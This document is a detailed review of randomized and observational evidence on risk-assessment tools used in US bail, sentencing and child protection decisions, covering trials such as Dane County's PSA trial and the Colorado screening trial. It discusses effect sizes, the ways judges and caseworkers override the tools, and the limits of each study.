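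*When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It argues that governments should pay for many more trials, because the search may be worth the cost even if it takes 50 attempts to find a programme that works. When a programme fails, they should also ask whether it never worked, staff delivered it badly, the comparison group got similar help elsewhere, or the study was too small. The essay suggests that trials of social programmes should almost always include a group that gets the cost of the programme in cash. A court could similarly compare a risk tool with spending the same money on text reminders for everyone.

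Stevenson's argument is strongest against the hope that trials will uncover a series of small reforms that transform criminal justice, and much weaker as a reason not to test a risk tool that a county already uses or is about to buy. If most programmes do little, an untested tool probably does little too, and the county needs a trial before it believes otherwise. A finding of no effect would also be useful, because the county could stop paying for the tool, or at least stop relying on it to justify jailing people. It would be a success if a large trial found that judges jailed fewer people while missed court dates stayed about the same.

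Her point about replication is harder to answer. A tool that helps in one county may have no effect in another, where judges' habits and jail space differ. A few good trials can't justify using a tool nationwide, and most counties are too small to run a convincing trial alone.

### Deciding by lot

Even an informative trial treats people differently for reasons that have nothing to do with them. This is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the tool helps, because then nobody is knowingly giving either group something worse. It is also fairly easy to defend when an agency can't introduce the tool everywhere at once. If a state can train staff in only ten courts this year, the other courts have to wait, and choosing the first ten by lot is at least as fair as choosing the ten that lobbied hardest.

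The best argument for randomizing is that adopting an untested tool without a trial is also an experiment on people. A court that gives such a tool to every judge on the same day exposes more defendants to its unknown effects than a trial would, and learns less about those effects.

The best argument against experiments is that defendants can't refuse to take part. Patients in a drug trial normally agree to join and can leave, but someone who has just been arrested can't pick another judge, and may spend weeks in jail because a random draw gave the judge a score or withheld it. Courts are also supposed to treat like cases alike. Wang and colleagues think lotteries may be unsuitable for bail for this reason, though they suggest them for choosing among qualified applicants for things like college places and research grants, where it is often impossible to predict who will do best. The control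 group in Manhattan is an uncomfortable example, because Vera had concluded that these people qualified for release and didn't tell the judge.

But luck already plays a large part in bail. The eight Philadelphia judges without the grid had the same mix of charge levels, yet the share of defendants they released without requiring cash ranged from 28 to 62 percent. Without a trial, similar cases would still be treated differently, though that doesn't excuse adding more luck. A trial of a tool also randomizes only the information or advice the judge receives, and the judge still has to decide each case under the law.

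The ethical case for a trial gets weaker as the evidence for the tool gets stronger. If Ludwig and colleagues' estimate for New York is right, a one-year trial that withheld the tool from half of all cases would send about 500 people to jail unnecessarily. Anyone confident in that estimate should oppose the trial. But the estimate is uncertain enough that a trial seems justified. It rests on an assumption about how judges respond to the tool, and the Philadelphia judges gave risk no extra weight when they had one.

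A court can also reduce the disadvantage to the comparison group by staggering the start. It could draw lots to give half the judges the tool in January and the rest in July, and compare the two groups' cases in the months between. The court can give the remaining judges the tool early if defendants clearly do better with it, or cancel the July start if they do worse.

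## Bail and sentencing tools

The best evidence on whether a modern risk tool changes what happens to defendants comes from the trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. People still in jail there about two days after an arrest go before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who runs first hearings. The commissioner can release them on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or set cash bail, which they must pay before leaving. Each hearing takes three to seven minutes.

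From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the PSA's results in a random half of these hearings. Court staff worked out each defendant's scores and violence flag, and the county's own table turned these into a recommendation on bail and supervision. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the software released the results only for even-numbered cases (The Practice, *Judging from Empirical Research*, 2017). Prosecutors and defence lawyers also got copies. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the results, and staff usually spoke up if a hearing was about to end without anyone mentioning them. The commissioner is therefore unlikely to have overlooked the PSA.

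Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarize the final results. Decisions moved modestly toward the recommendations. People with high scores got cash bail more often when the commissioner saw the PSA, and people with low scores got it less often. These are the decisions for people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime:

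| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

The outcomes hardly differed. New criminal activity occurred before the end of the case in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. There was also no statistically significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

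Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect", but a null result cannot establish that. The trial covered 2,262 arrests in its first 12 months and, if the next 18 months were similar, about 5,700 in total. With that many arrests, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on new crime runs from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 3 points, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

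Jason Hanson, the commissioner who held most of the hearings, told the researchers before any results were available that the PSA was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. When they asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crime or jail time.

### How many decisions the PSA changed

Two other papers analyse 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, counting only each person's first case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found little overall effect on decisions or behaviour. The commissioner gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people without the PSA and 705 of the 948 with it. This is compatible with the shift in the final results, because harsher decisions for high scorers and more lenient ones for low scorers can cancel out in the total.

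Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. The data included only 400 women, so these hints justify little more than checking again in a larger study.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the commissioner's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including recommendations the commissioner never saw.

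| Commissioner's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommends cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommends a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In the right-hand column, the commissioner's decisions match the PSA's recommendations three-quarters of the time, but he would have made the recommended decision in 70 percent of cases without the PSA. If he never rejected an option just because the PSA recommended it, the tool changed about 5.6 percent of his decisions.

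Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested whether the PSA improved his decisions. They counted a decision as correct if it gave a signature bond to someone who would stay out of trouble on one, or cash bail to someone who wouldn't. Nobody knows how the people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because of the randomization, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would get into trouble on one. If fewer people released on signature bonds get into trouble in the PSA group, the commissioner must have given cash bail to more of those who would have. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups' error rates without knowing either one, and they found no significant difference.

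They also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation automatically. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the commissioner set it in a quarter when deciding without the PSA. Following the PSA would have meant more cash bail for people who didn't need it, with no clear evidence of more cash bail for people who did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the New York simulation, in which an algorithm did much better than judges. The New York algorithm was a far more complex machine-learning model, and Dane County's own table set how high a score had to be before the PSA recommended cash bail. A more lenient table would have produced fewer cash bail recommendations from the same scores.

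### Why the outcomes stayed the same

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. A commissioner who trusted the scores would often have distinguished between people with a similar risk of missing court.

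The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the commissioner's decision would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of arrested people. These responsive cases would get into trouble on a signature bond but not, for example, on low cash bail.

An estimate like this has to compare similar people who got different decisions, since nobody gets both. In an invented example, 30 percent of people with matching records get into trouble on a signature bond and 25 percent on low cash bail. If bail never makes anyone behave worse, then 5 in 100 are responsive, 25 get into trouble either way and 70 stay out of it either way. Imai and colleagues developed a method of this kind for the trial and discuss what could go wrong with it. Raising the money for bail might push some people into crime, which would violate the assumption that bail never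 makes anyone behave worse. The commissioner also knew things missing from the data, such as the police account of the arrest and sometimes whether the person had a job or family nearby. If he used that knowledge to assign cash bail to riskier people, the true share of responsive cases is higher than the estimate.

Still, 5 percent is low enough to explain the result almost by itself. If the PSA changed 5.6 percent of decisions and 5 percent of those cases were responsive, it affected the behaviour of about 3 people in 1,000. Some of them would have behaved worse, because some of the changed decisions were more lenient. A study in a single county could not detect an effect that small.

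A much more accurate score might not help either. Someone who will miss court whatever happens should get a high score, but cash bail won't make them appear. To prevent missed court dates, the commissioner would need to predict whose attendance bail would change, not just who is likely to miss court. If the 5 percent estimate is roughly right, it also supports using less cash bail, with or without a risk tool.

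### One commissioner

The trial's biggest weakness is that it mostly tested how one person used the PSA. Hanson held the overwhelming majority of the hearings, so even thousands of cases provide very little evidence of how another judge would respond. Philadelphia's experiment in the early 1980s was better in this respect because it compared two groups of judges.

Randomizing cases also meant that what Hanson learned from the PSA could affect his decisions in the comparison group. He told the researchers that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing its output in cases where he couldn't see it, though he was rarely sure. If he acted on those guesses, the trial would understate the tool's effect. His decisions still differed between the two groups, so the guessing can't have hidden the effect completely.

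The PSA could also affect people through supervision. When the commissioner referred someone for supervision without specifying a level, staff used the PSA's recommended level in one group and their own judgment in the other. The final report's comparison of outcomes includes any effect of this difference, but the analyses by Imai and colleagues and by Ben-Michael and colleagues don't, because they assume that the PSA affects behaviour only through the choice of bail.

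### The trials in Iowa

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, which ran the Dane County trial, started two more in Iowa in 2018. The Polk County trial randomized hearings by booking number, and the Linn County trial randomized people, so that someone arrested twice would stay in the same group. The lab planned to randomize for two years and then follow everyone for another two.

The foundation behind the PSA asked for a report that December. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, reported no credible evidence of an effect in either direction and said they did not endorse their own figures. Polk County had held more than 9,000 hearings by then, but only 5,233 of the cases had ended. Cases that end quickly probably involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records, so they were a poor guide to the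 rest. The researchers asked for the trials to be allowed to finish.

Iowa gave up the PSA without finding out whether it worked. In 2018 Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed a ban on the tool but ordered the pilot programme to end on December 31, well short of the four years the researchers needed (Iowa Public Radio, 2018). The legislature passed similar language the next year and she let it stand, according to *Q regarding end to public safety assessment*, a journalist's email to her office (Belin, 2019).

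In January 2024 the Lab was still pursuing trials in other places and planned to report combined results. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, includes evidence from randomized courtroom trials only in Dane County.

### Studies without randomization

Studies that didn't randomize tend to make risk tools look better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 analysis that pooled 22 such studies and found that risk tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. A court that locked up half of all defendants would, with 37 percent lower odds, lock up about 39 percent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysts rated the overall evidence as weak.

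That bias could have arisen in Dane County. In July 2016, nine months before it began using the PSA, the county sped up its first hearings, which cut the average wait in jail from more than 65 hours to about 48. It began offering text-message reminders of court dates the same month it introduced the PSA. Anyone who compared the years before and after could easily have credited the PSA with any drop in jail time or missed court dates that these other changes caused.

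The same problem appears in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the research organization MDRC studied the PSA and the policy changes that came with it. After these took effect, judges and magistrates relied less on money bail and released more people, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But APPR reports that the biggest change came at the first hearing before a magistrate, when nobody had completed the PSA yet, so its score couldn't have influenced those decisions. MDRC's researchers suggest that adopting the PSA changed the local culture. That may be true, but a county could perhaps get the same change from a new policy without adopting a tool.

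Other before-and-after studies in APPR's collection have similar problems:

- In Yakima County, Washington, the share of people released rose from 53 to 73 percent, with no statistically significant change in court attendance or public safety. The study had 250 cases from before the reforms and 250 from after, so it could have missed a rise of several percentage points in missed court dates.
- In Lucas County, Ohio, missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 percent and new arrests from 20 to 15 percent. But the county was also booking about 1,600 fewer people into jail each year, so the two periods covered different kinds of defendants. The researchers also tried to replicate an earlier study of the county's PSA reforms and couldn't.
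- New Jersey nearly eliminated money bail when it adopted the PSA, and people spent less time in jail in the month after arrest. Nobody can tell from this how much the scores contributed.

Kentucky is a better test of a risk tool, because its courts were already using one when a 2011 law required judges to consider it. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail but later returned to their old habits, and the rise in releases was small and temporary. Missed court dates and new crime before trial also rose somewhat. The law therefore didn't produce the combination that supporters of risk tools hope for, which is more releases with fewer missed court dates and less crime.

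Alex Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Kentucky's judges received a recommendation against money bail only for people below a certain level of risk. Albright compared cases just above and below that level and found that the recommendation itself made judges more lenient. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone on official advice may get less blame if that person commits a violent crime. If so, a county could change judges' decisions by rewriting the recommendations, without improving the predictions.

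The most encouraging of these studies comes from a large county in Texas. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared cases just before and just after the county adopted a risk score. They found that defendants, mainly poor ones, were released without money bail more often and spent less time in jail. They found no increase in violent crime before trial, but saw signs of a small rise in nonviolent crime. The comparison can't separate the score's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, or show whether the effect faded later, as it did in Kentucky.

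### Sentencing in Virginia

Risk tools are harder to apply to sentencing, because a judge also has to consider how much punishment a person deserves. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool that identified low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges used the scores less over time.

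The judges' overrides help explain this. Judges were often lenient with young people, even though the young are more likely to reoffend. This may be reasonable, since many people think an 18-year-old is less to blame for a crime than a 40-year-old, but it means a judge can agree with the score and still not follow it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges also departed from the tool's advice in ways associated with marital status, employment and race. Black defendants got longer sentences than the advice implied, which is much harder to defend than leniency toward the young.

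Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice on diversion. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The simulation still has the problem of selective labels, because it assigns people in prison the reoffending rate of released people with the same score. Even if its estimates are right, whether the overrides were bad depends on how much extra crime Virginians would accept in exchange for less imprisonment.

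### When judges override

Overrides are common everywhere researchers have looked. In Scott County, Iowa, judges followed the PSA only 35 percent of the time in the first few months, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*. As Dane County shows, this figure doesn't measure the tool's influence unless we also know how often judges would have made the recommended decision without it. But 35 percent is too low for the PSA to have determined most decisions there.

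Whether judges override in the right cases matters more. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA made the commissioner better at picking out the cases where the tool was wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, compared the overrides of 62 bail judges with what an algorithm would have done. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses do little to predict whether someone will get into trouble before trial.

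This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just 62 judges. Still, a court could act on it by telling judges which facts have proved useful for overriding the tool and which haven't, rather than banning overrides, which would also prevent the good ones.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little support in courtroom studies for the worry, often raised by critics, that judges will defer too much to risk tools. The declining use of scores in Virginia is evidence against it. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people don't change their minds easily. In one, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases.

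### Where each tool fell short

A risk tool can fail because it predicts poorly, because judges don't act on it, or because the decision it informs has little effect on what people do. The studies suggest that the reason varies from place to place.

| Place | Did decisions change? | Did outcomes improve? | Most likely problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County | Yes, about 6% of them | No detectable change | Weak prediction, and bail that affected few people |
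| Kentucky | Yes, but the change faded | Slightly more release, with more missed court dates and crime | Judges returned to old habits |
| Virginia | Yes, but less over time | No clear fall in reoffending | Judges had aims besides preventing crime |
| Mecklenburg County | Yes, mostly before the score existed | More release, with no rise in missed court dates | The study can't isolate the score |
| Texas county | Yes | Less time in jail, perhaps slightly more nonviolent crime | None obvious, but the study can't isolate the score |

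The last column is partly guesswork. Only Dane County has an estimate of how many people respond to the decision, so the other places may have the same problem without anyone having noticed.

A county could look for two of these problems before it adopts a tool. A local validation study might have shown Dane County that the PSA's predictions were weak. A county could also compare the defendants of lenient and strict judges to see whether bail changes behaviour, which doesn't require a risk tool. But it can't check in advance how judges will respond to a tool. Their response faded in both Kentucky and Virginia, so a county that studies the effects for only a few months could easily mistake a temporary change for a permanent one.

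## Child protection screening tools

Risk tools have a better record in child protection than in bail. Two randomized trials, one in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania, found signs that children were safer when staff could see the tool's score. But the trials measured safety in different ways, and the Colorado measure is much easier to trust.

US child protection agencies get about four million calls a year about suspected abuse or neglect, involving a tenth of the country's children. Staff can't visit every family, so they decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate. They have the caller's account, which may leave out important details, and any files the agency has on the family. A child may be badly hurt if they wrongly close a report, but a needless investigation puts a family through an intrusive and often frightening process and uses up time that another child needed.

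Most of the tools discussed here search a child welfare agency's records for a family's history and turn it into a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used one since 2016. Its first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department says it dropped this prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

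### The Colorado trial

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. After someone read the caller's account aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The screen showed a score for each child in randomly chosen families and no scores for the other families. The team then talked until everyone agreed on what to do.

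A score of 1 meant that a child had less than a 0.5 percent chance of removal within two years, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance, and a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance. The model's AUC was 0.76, well above the PSA's 0.55 to 0.68. The model used nothing from the current report, and workers could already look up nearly all the information it did use. Managers encouraged teams to check the score but didn't require it, and the teams recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. The teams had also practised on examples where the score should not determine their decision. For instance, a child with no history gets a low score, but state law still requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

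Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again. The average child had 2.2 reports during the trial, so if the researchers had randomly assigned families again at each report, many in the comparison group would soon have had a decision made with the score.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial. They counted six kinds of visit that previous research had linked to abuse or neglect. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

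| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 14 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 8 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

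An index that gives the six equal weight fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall.

All six estimates are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but none is individually statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The estimated fall was 29 percent in the paper's 2025 version and has changed as the researchers revised their analysis.

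The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish their plans for trials, is some evidence that the researchers didn't just pick the outcomes that looked best. The original 2020 plan included hospital visits for injuries. The researchers added a more detailed list of outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the hospital records. However, they did not specify the combined index in advance, and that is the result that is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

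### How the score could have helped

At every score, the chance of an investigation was about the same with or without the tool, so extra investigations of high-scoring children don't explain the result. Grimon and Mills think the score helped teams make better use of information it didn't contain. Because the score already summarized the family's history, workers could spend more effort on the new allegation and on recent changes at home.

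Some of the evidence supports this. When teams had the score, investigators, who didn't see it, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent when teams didn't have it. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm later, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognizing low-risk cases. In their notes, the teams wrote more often about siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior" more often. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

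Still, better choices about whom to investigate would have to be very effective to explain the whole result. Suppose that, for every 100 children, the score led teams to investigate 10 they would otherwise have passed over, and to drop 10 others who came to no extra harm. To lower the average by 0.05 standard deviations, the 10 newly investigated children would each need to improve by 0.5 standard deviations, about the gap between children the agency removed to foster care during the trial and those it didn't. They would also have to avoid about one injury visit for every three children, when the comparison group had only one for every six.

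This could happen if the 10 included a few children in serious danger. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index fell from 1.5 percent without the score to about 0.6 percent with it, or roughly 20 fewer children. But Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison, and a result that depends on so few children could be quite different in another county. The tool probably did some good, but it likely reduced injuries by less than 21 percent.

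The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, while Grimon and Mills value the public savings at $62,500 for each child who avoids maltreatment, or $1.25 million for 20 children. Some of those children had probably suffered maltreatment already, so preventing more of it may save less. The tool would still pay for itself at a quarter of the estimated savings.

### Gaps between groups, and decisions by score alone

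Critics often worry that a score based on past agency decisions will repeat the prejudices in them. In the Colorado comparison group, girls, Hispanic children and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. Black children did too, though this finding is less certain. The estimated gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller when teams could see the score, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested jointly, but a software problem had produced that result.

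The evidence on who gets investigated is somewhat better. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children no longer investigated under this rule would have been no worse off. Even so, the rule did no better than teams who could see the score, and it would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children. In the New York bail simulation, by contrast, the algorithm did much better than judges. One reason for the difference may be that the child protection tool uses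 no information about the current allegation.

### The Northampton trial

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports the second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The trial randomized whether supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score along with the usual records.

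| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who received the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Effect on decisions | Different children investigated, but no more of them overall | More foster placements and services for children at highest predicted risk, little change for others |
| Effect on safety | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |
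| Effect on racial gaps | Gap in harm narrowed, but not significantly | No evidence of wider gaps in decisions or outcomes |

The Northampton supervisors did more for children with high scores, as the tool's designers would probably expect. The Colorado teams did not, and one likely reason is the stage at which they saw the score. A team screening hotline reports mostly decides whether to investigate, and the law determines some of those decisions regardless of the family's history. Many high-scoring children in Colorado also had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. A supervisor overseeing a case can order services or press for a placement, and a family's long history may be more relevant to those decisions.

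The way staff learned to use the score may also have mattered. The Colorado teams had practised setting it aside when it conflicted with the allegation. Jason Baron says in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the Northampton tool prompts staff to "pay particular attention to that family", without telling them to remove a child. Such a prompt could easily lead staff to take more action on families with high scores. These explanations are guesses, since neither trial varied the stage or the training.

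It is also unclear whether more foster placements helped the children. The placements may have protected them from danger. But a United Nations report cited by StateScoop found that more than 75 percent of US removals follow allegations of neglect, which in many cases stem from poor housing, lack of food or other effects of poverty. Some of those families might have done better with money or practical help. Finding out would require tracking how the placed children fare over several years, which a count of later child protection reports doesn't show.

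### Outcomes that the agency produces

The biggest difficulty with the Northampton result is that the agency's own decisions affect the number of later reports. Once a child is in foster care, their teachers and neighbours have much less reason to report the parents.

Suppose a county handles 1,000 children a year, and 400 of them are reported again within 12 months. A tool then leads the county to place 50 more of the children in foster care. If those 50 would have been reported at the average rate, and nobody reports them while they are in care, repeat reports fall by about 20, or 5 percent, even if the placements made no child safer. The fall would be larger if the county chose children with high scores, who would probably have been reported more often than average. Part of the improvement in Northampton could be real, but a fall in reports is hard to interpret when placements also rise.

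The opposite bias is also possible. A family that starts receiving services meets more professionals, many of whom must by law report any suspicion of abuse, so reports might rise even as the child becomes safer.

| Measure | Who determines it | How it could change when safety doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later reports | Teachers, doctors, police, relatives and neighbours | Foster care removes the child from the home, or services bring more people who must report |
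| Confirmed maltreatment | The agency's investigators | The agency investigates more families or changes its standard of proof |
| Foster placements | Agency staff and courts | Staff become more willing to seek removal |
| Hospital visits | Families and hospital staff | Families avoid hospitals, or an investigator sends a child for a check-up |

Researchers have disagreed about whether more or less agency action counts as an improvement. In Allegheny County, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, treated a decision to investigate as more accurate if the agency then took further action. This measure of accuracy would rise if investigators simply became more willing to open cases. Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), listed a lower removal rate among the hoped-for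 long-term benefits. In Northampton, more removals of high-scoring children look like a sign that the tool is directing attention to the right children. Each choice is defensible, but a measure is a poor basis for judging a tool if either a rise or a fall can count as success.

A tool that predicts removal can also help make its own predictions come true, if supervisors who see a high score become more likely to remove the child. A later validation study would find the tool more accurate, as in the radiotherapy example, whether or not the extra removals helped anyone.

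Hospital records avoid most of this, because a doctor treats a broken arm whether or not the agency opened a case. But most childhood injuries have nothing to do with abuse, and a great deal of neglect never leads to a hospital visit. An investigator may also send a child to a doctor, so Grimon and Mills ignored the first 30 days. Parents who fear the agency might stay away from hospitals, but the researchers found no significant drop in hospital visits overall.

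The choice of measure could have reversed the conclusion in Colorado. Repeat reports fell by a statistically insignificant 5 percent, so evaluators who relied on them would probably have concluded that the tool had no effect. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm more often, fell by 12.5 percent, while reports from schools and other educators rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change is statistically significant, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that the total number of reports depends on the habits of the people who call as well as on real danger. The trial also had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals, so its results can't rule out an effect on foster care like the one in Northampton.

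### A trial in which the score changed little

An earlier Colorado trial is less encouraging. Douglas County introduced its tool in a year-long randomized trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre, at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, developed the tool with the county. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who did not help develop it, evaluated the trial in a 2022 working paper, later published in a journal.

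In the trial, discussions were slightly shorter with the tool, and there was some change in investigation rates. The trial assigned the tool to teams on particular days, so a family could have one report discussed without the score and the next with it. The pandemic then disrupted the trial. As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial had too little statistical power to show whether the score affected what happened to children later.

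The trial produced an unusually good record of how people use a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some with the score and some without, and found only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 prompted a worker to point out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of a child's cuts.

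Workers usually welcomed a score that matched their own judgment and explained away one that didn't. For example, they said that a 19 reflected old problems that the agency had already investigated. Scores in the middle were of little use to people who had to choose between yes and no. "That's a very neutral number for me," one worker said of a 12. The screen also gave the actual chance of removal for each score, but the workers didn't discuss it.

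The timing of the score may help explain why it had so little influence. Douglas County told teams to reach an initial assessment before looking at the score. In the later Colorado trial, teams saw it before they had finished deliberating. Using a score while deciding is easier than reversing a decision that colleagues have just agreed on. No trial has directly tested the effect of timing, though an agency could do so cheaply by randomizing when its teams open the score.

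The transcripts come from the first months of one county's tool, and workers knew researchers were watching. They also show only the changes of mind that people voiced. In the later Colorado trial, the benefit seems to have come from a shift in what teams discussed, which might not look like a change of mind in a transcript.

### Studies without randomization

In a large county in the western United States, a software limitation meant that teams could see risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which gave researchers another way to test a tool. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the two sets of meetings with a difference-in-differences design, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. The design accounts for lasting differences between morning and afternoon meetings, such as more experienced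 staff in the mornings.

When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive response for the cases they accepted. They didn't treat high-risk reports differently. The effects were small and faded over time, as they did among judges in Kentucky and Virginia. Sparing low-risk families an investigation is a benefit if the children stay safe, but screening decisions alone can't show whether they do.

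In Allegheny County, researchers have mainly compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The county's Department of Human Services acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that such methods are less robust than a randomized trial. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals. The paper also concludes from an analysis of errors that children in both groups were better off. Grimon and Mills, discussing an earlier version of the paper together with the 2019 evaluation, consider the evidence on children's welfare less clear than the evidence on racial gaps.

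Martin Eiermann's 2024 study was broader, using data from 121 counties. It covered tools that staff use during investigations rather than when they screen calls. Haim and Vaithianathan report that it found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions may have increased for children from poorer families. Confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent among investigated children, which could mean that fewer children were maltreated or that investigators confirmed maltreatment less readily.

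Developers of these tools took part in several of the studies. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study and the 2026 Allegheny study. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who worked with her on the Douglas County tool, also co-wrote the 2026 Allegheny study. Grimon and Mills did not develop the tool, but Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and random assignments for their trial, and the trial's registration once listed an investigator from her university. The hospital outcomes are reassuring here too, because neither the developers nor the agency produced them.

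Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's human services department, told StateScoop that these tools help workers make less biased decisions than they would by gut feeling alone. The 2026 Allegheny study supports her claim about racial bias, but it used a before-and-after comparison rather than a trial.

The federal government is encouraging more states to adopt such tools. StateScoop reports that officials held a meeting to promote them to 21 state and local agencies, and that Idaho planned to start a pilot in January and go statewide in March. Two months is long enough to find out whether the software works and whether staff use it, but probably not whether it reduces injuries. The Colorado trial ran for 17 months, and its estimate of the effect on injuries was still too uncertain to rule out no effect.

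## Predictive policing

Some police risk tools forecast where crime will happen, and others list people who are likely to commit or suffer it. A wrong forecast about a place mostly wastes officers' time, though it can also lead to more stops and arrests of the people who live there. If a tool wrongly lists a person, police can end up visiting that person's home.

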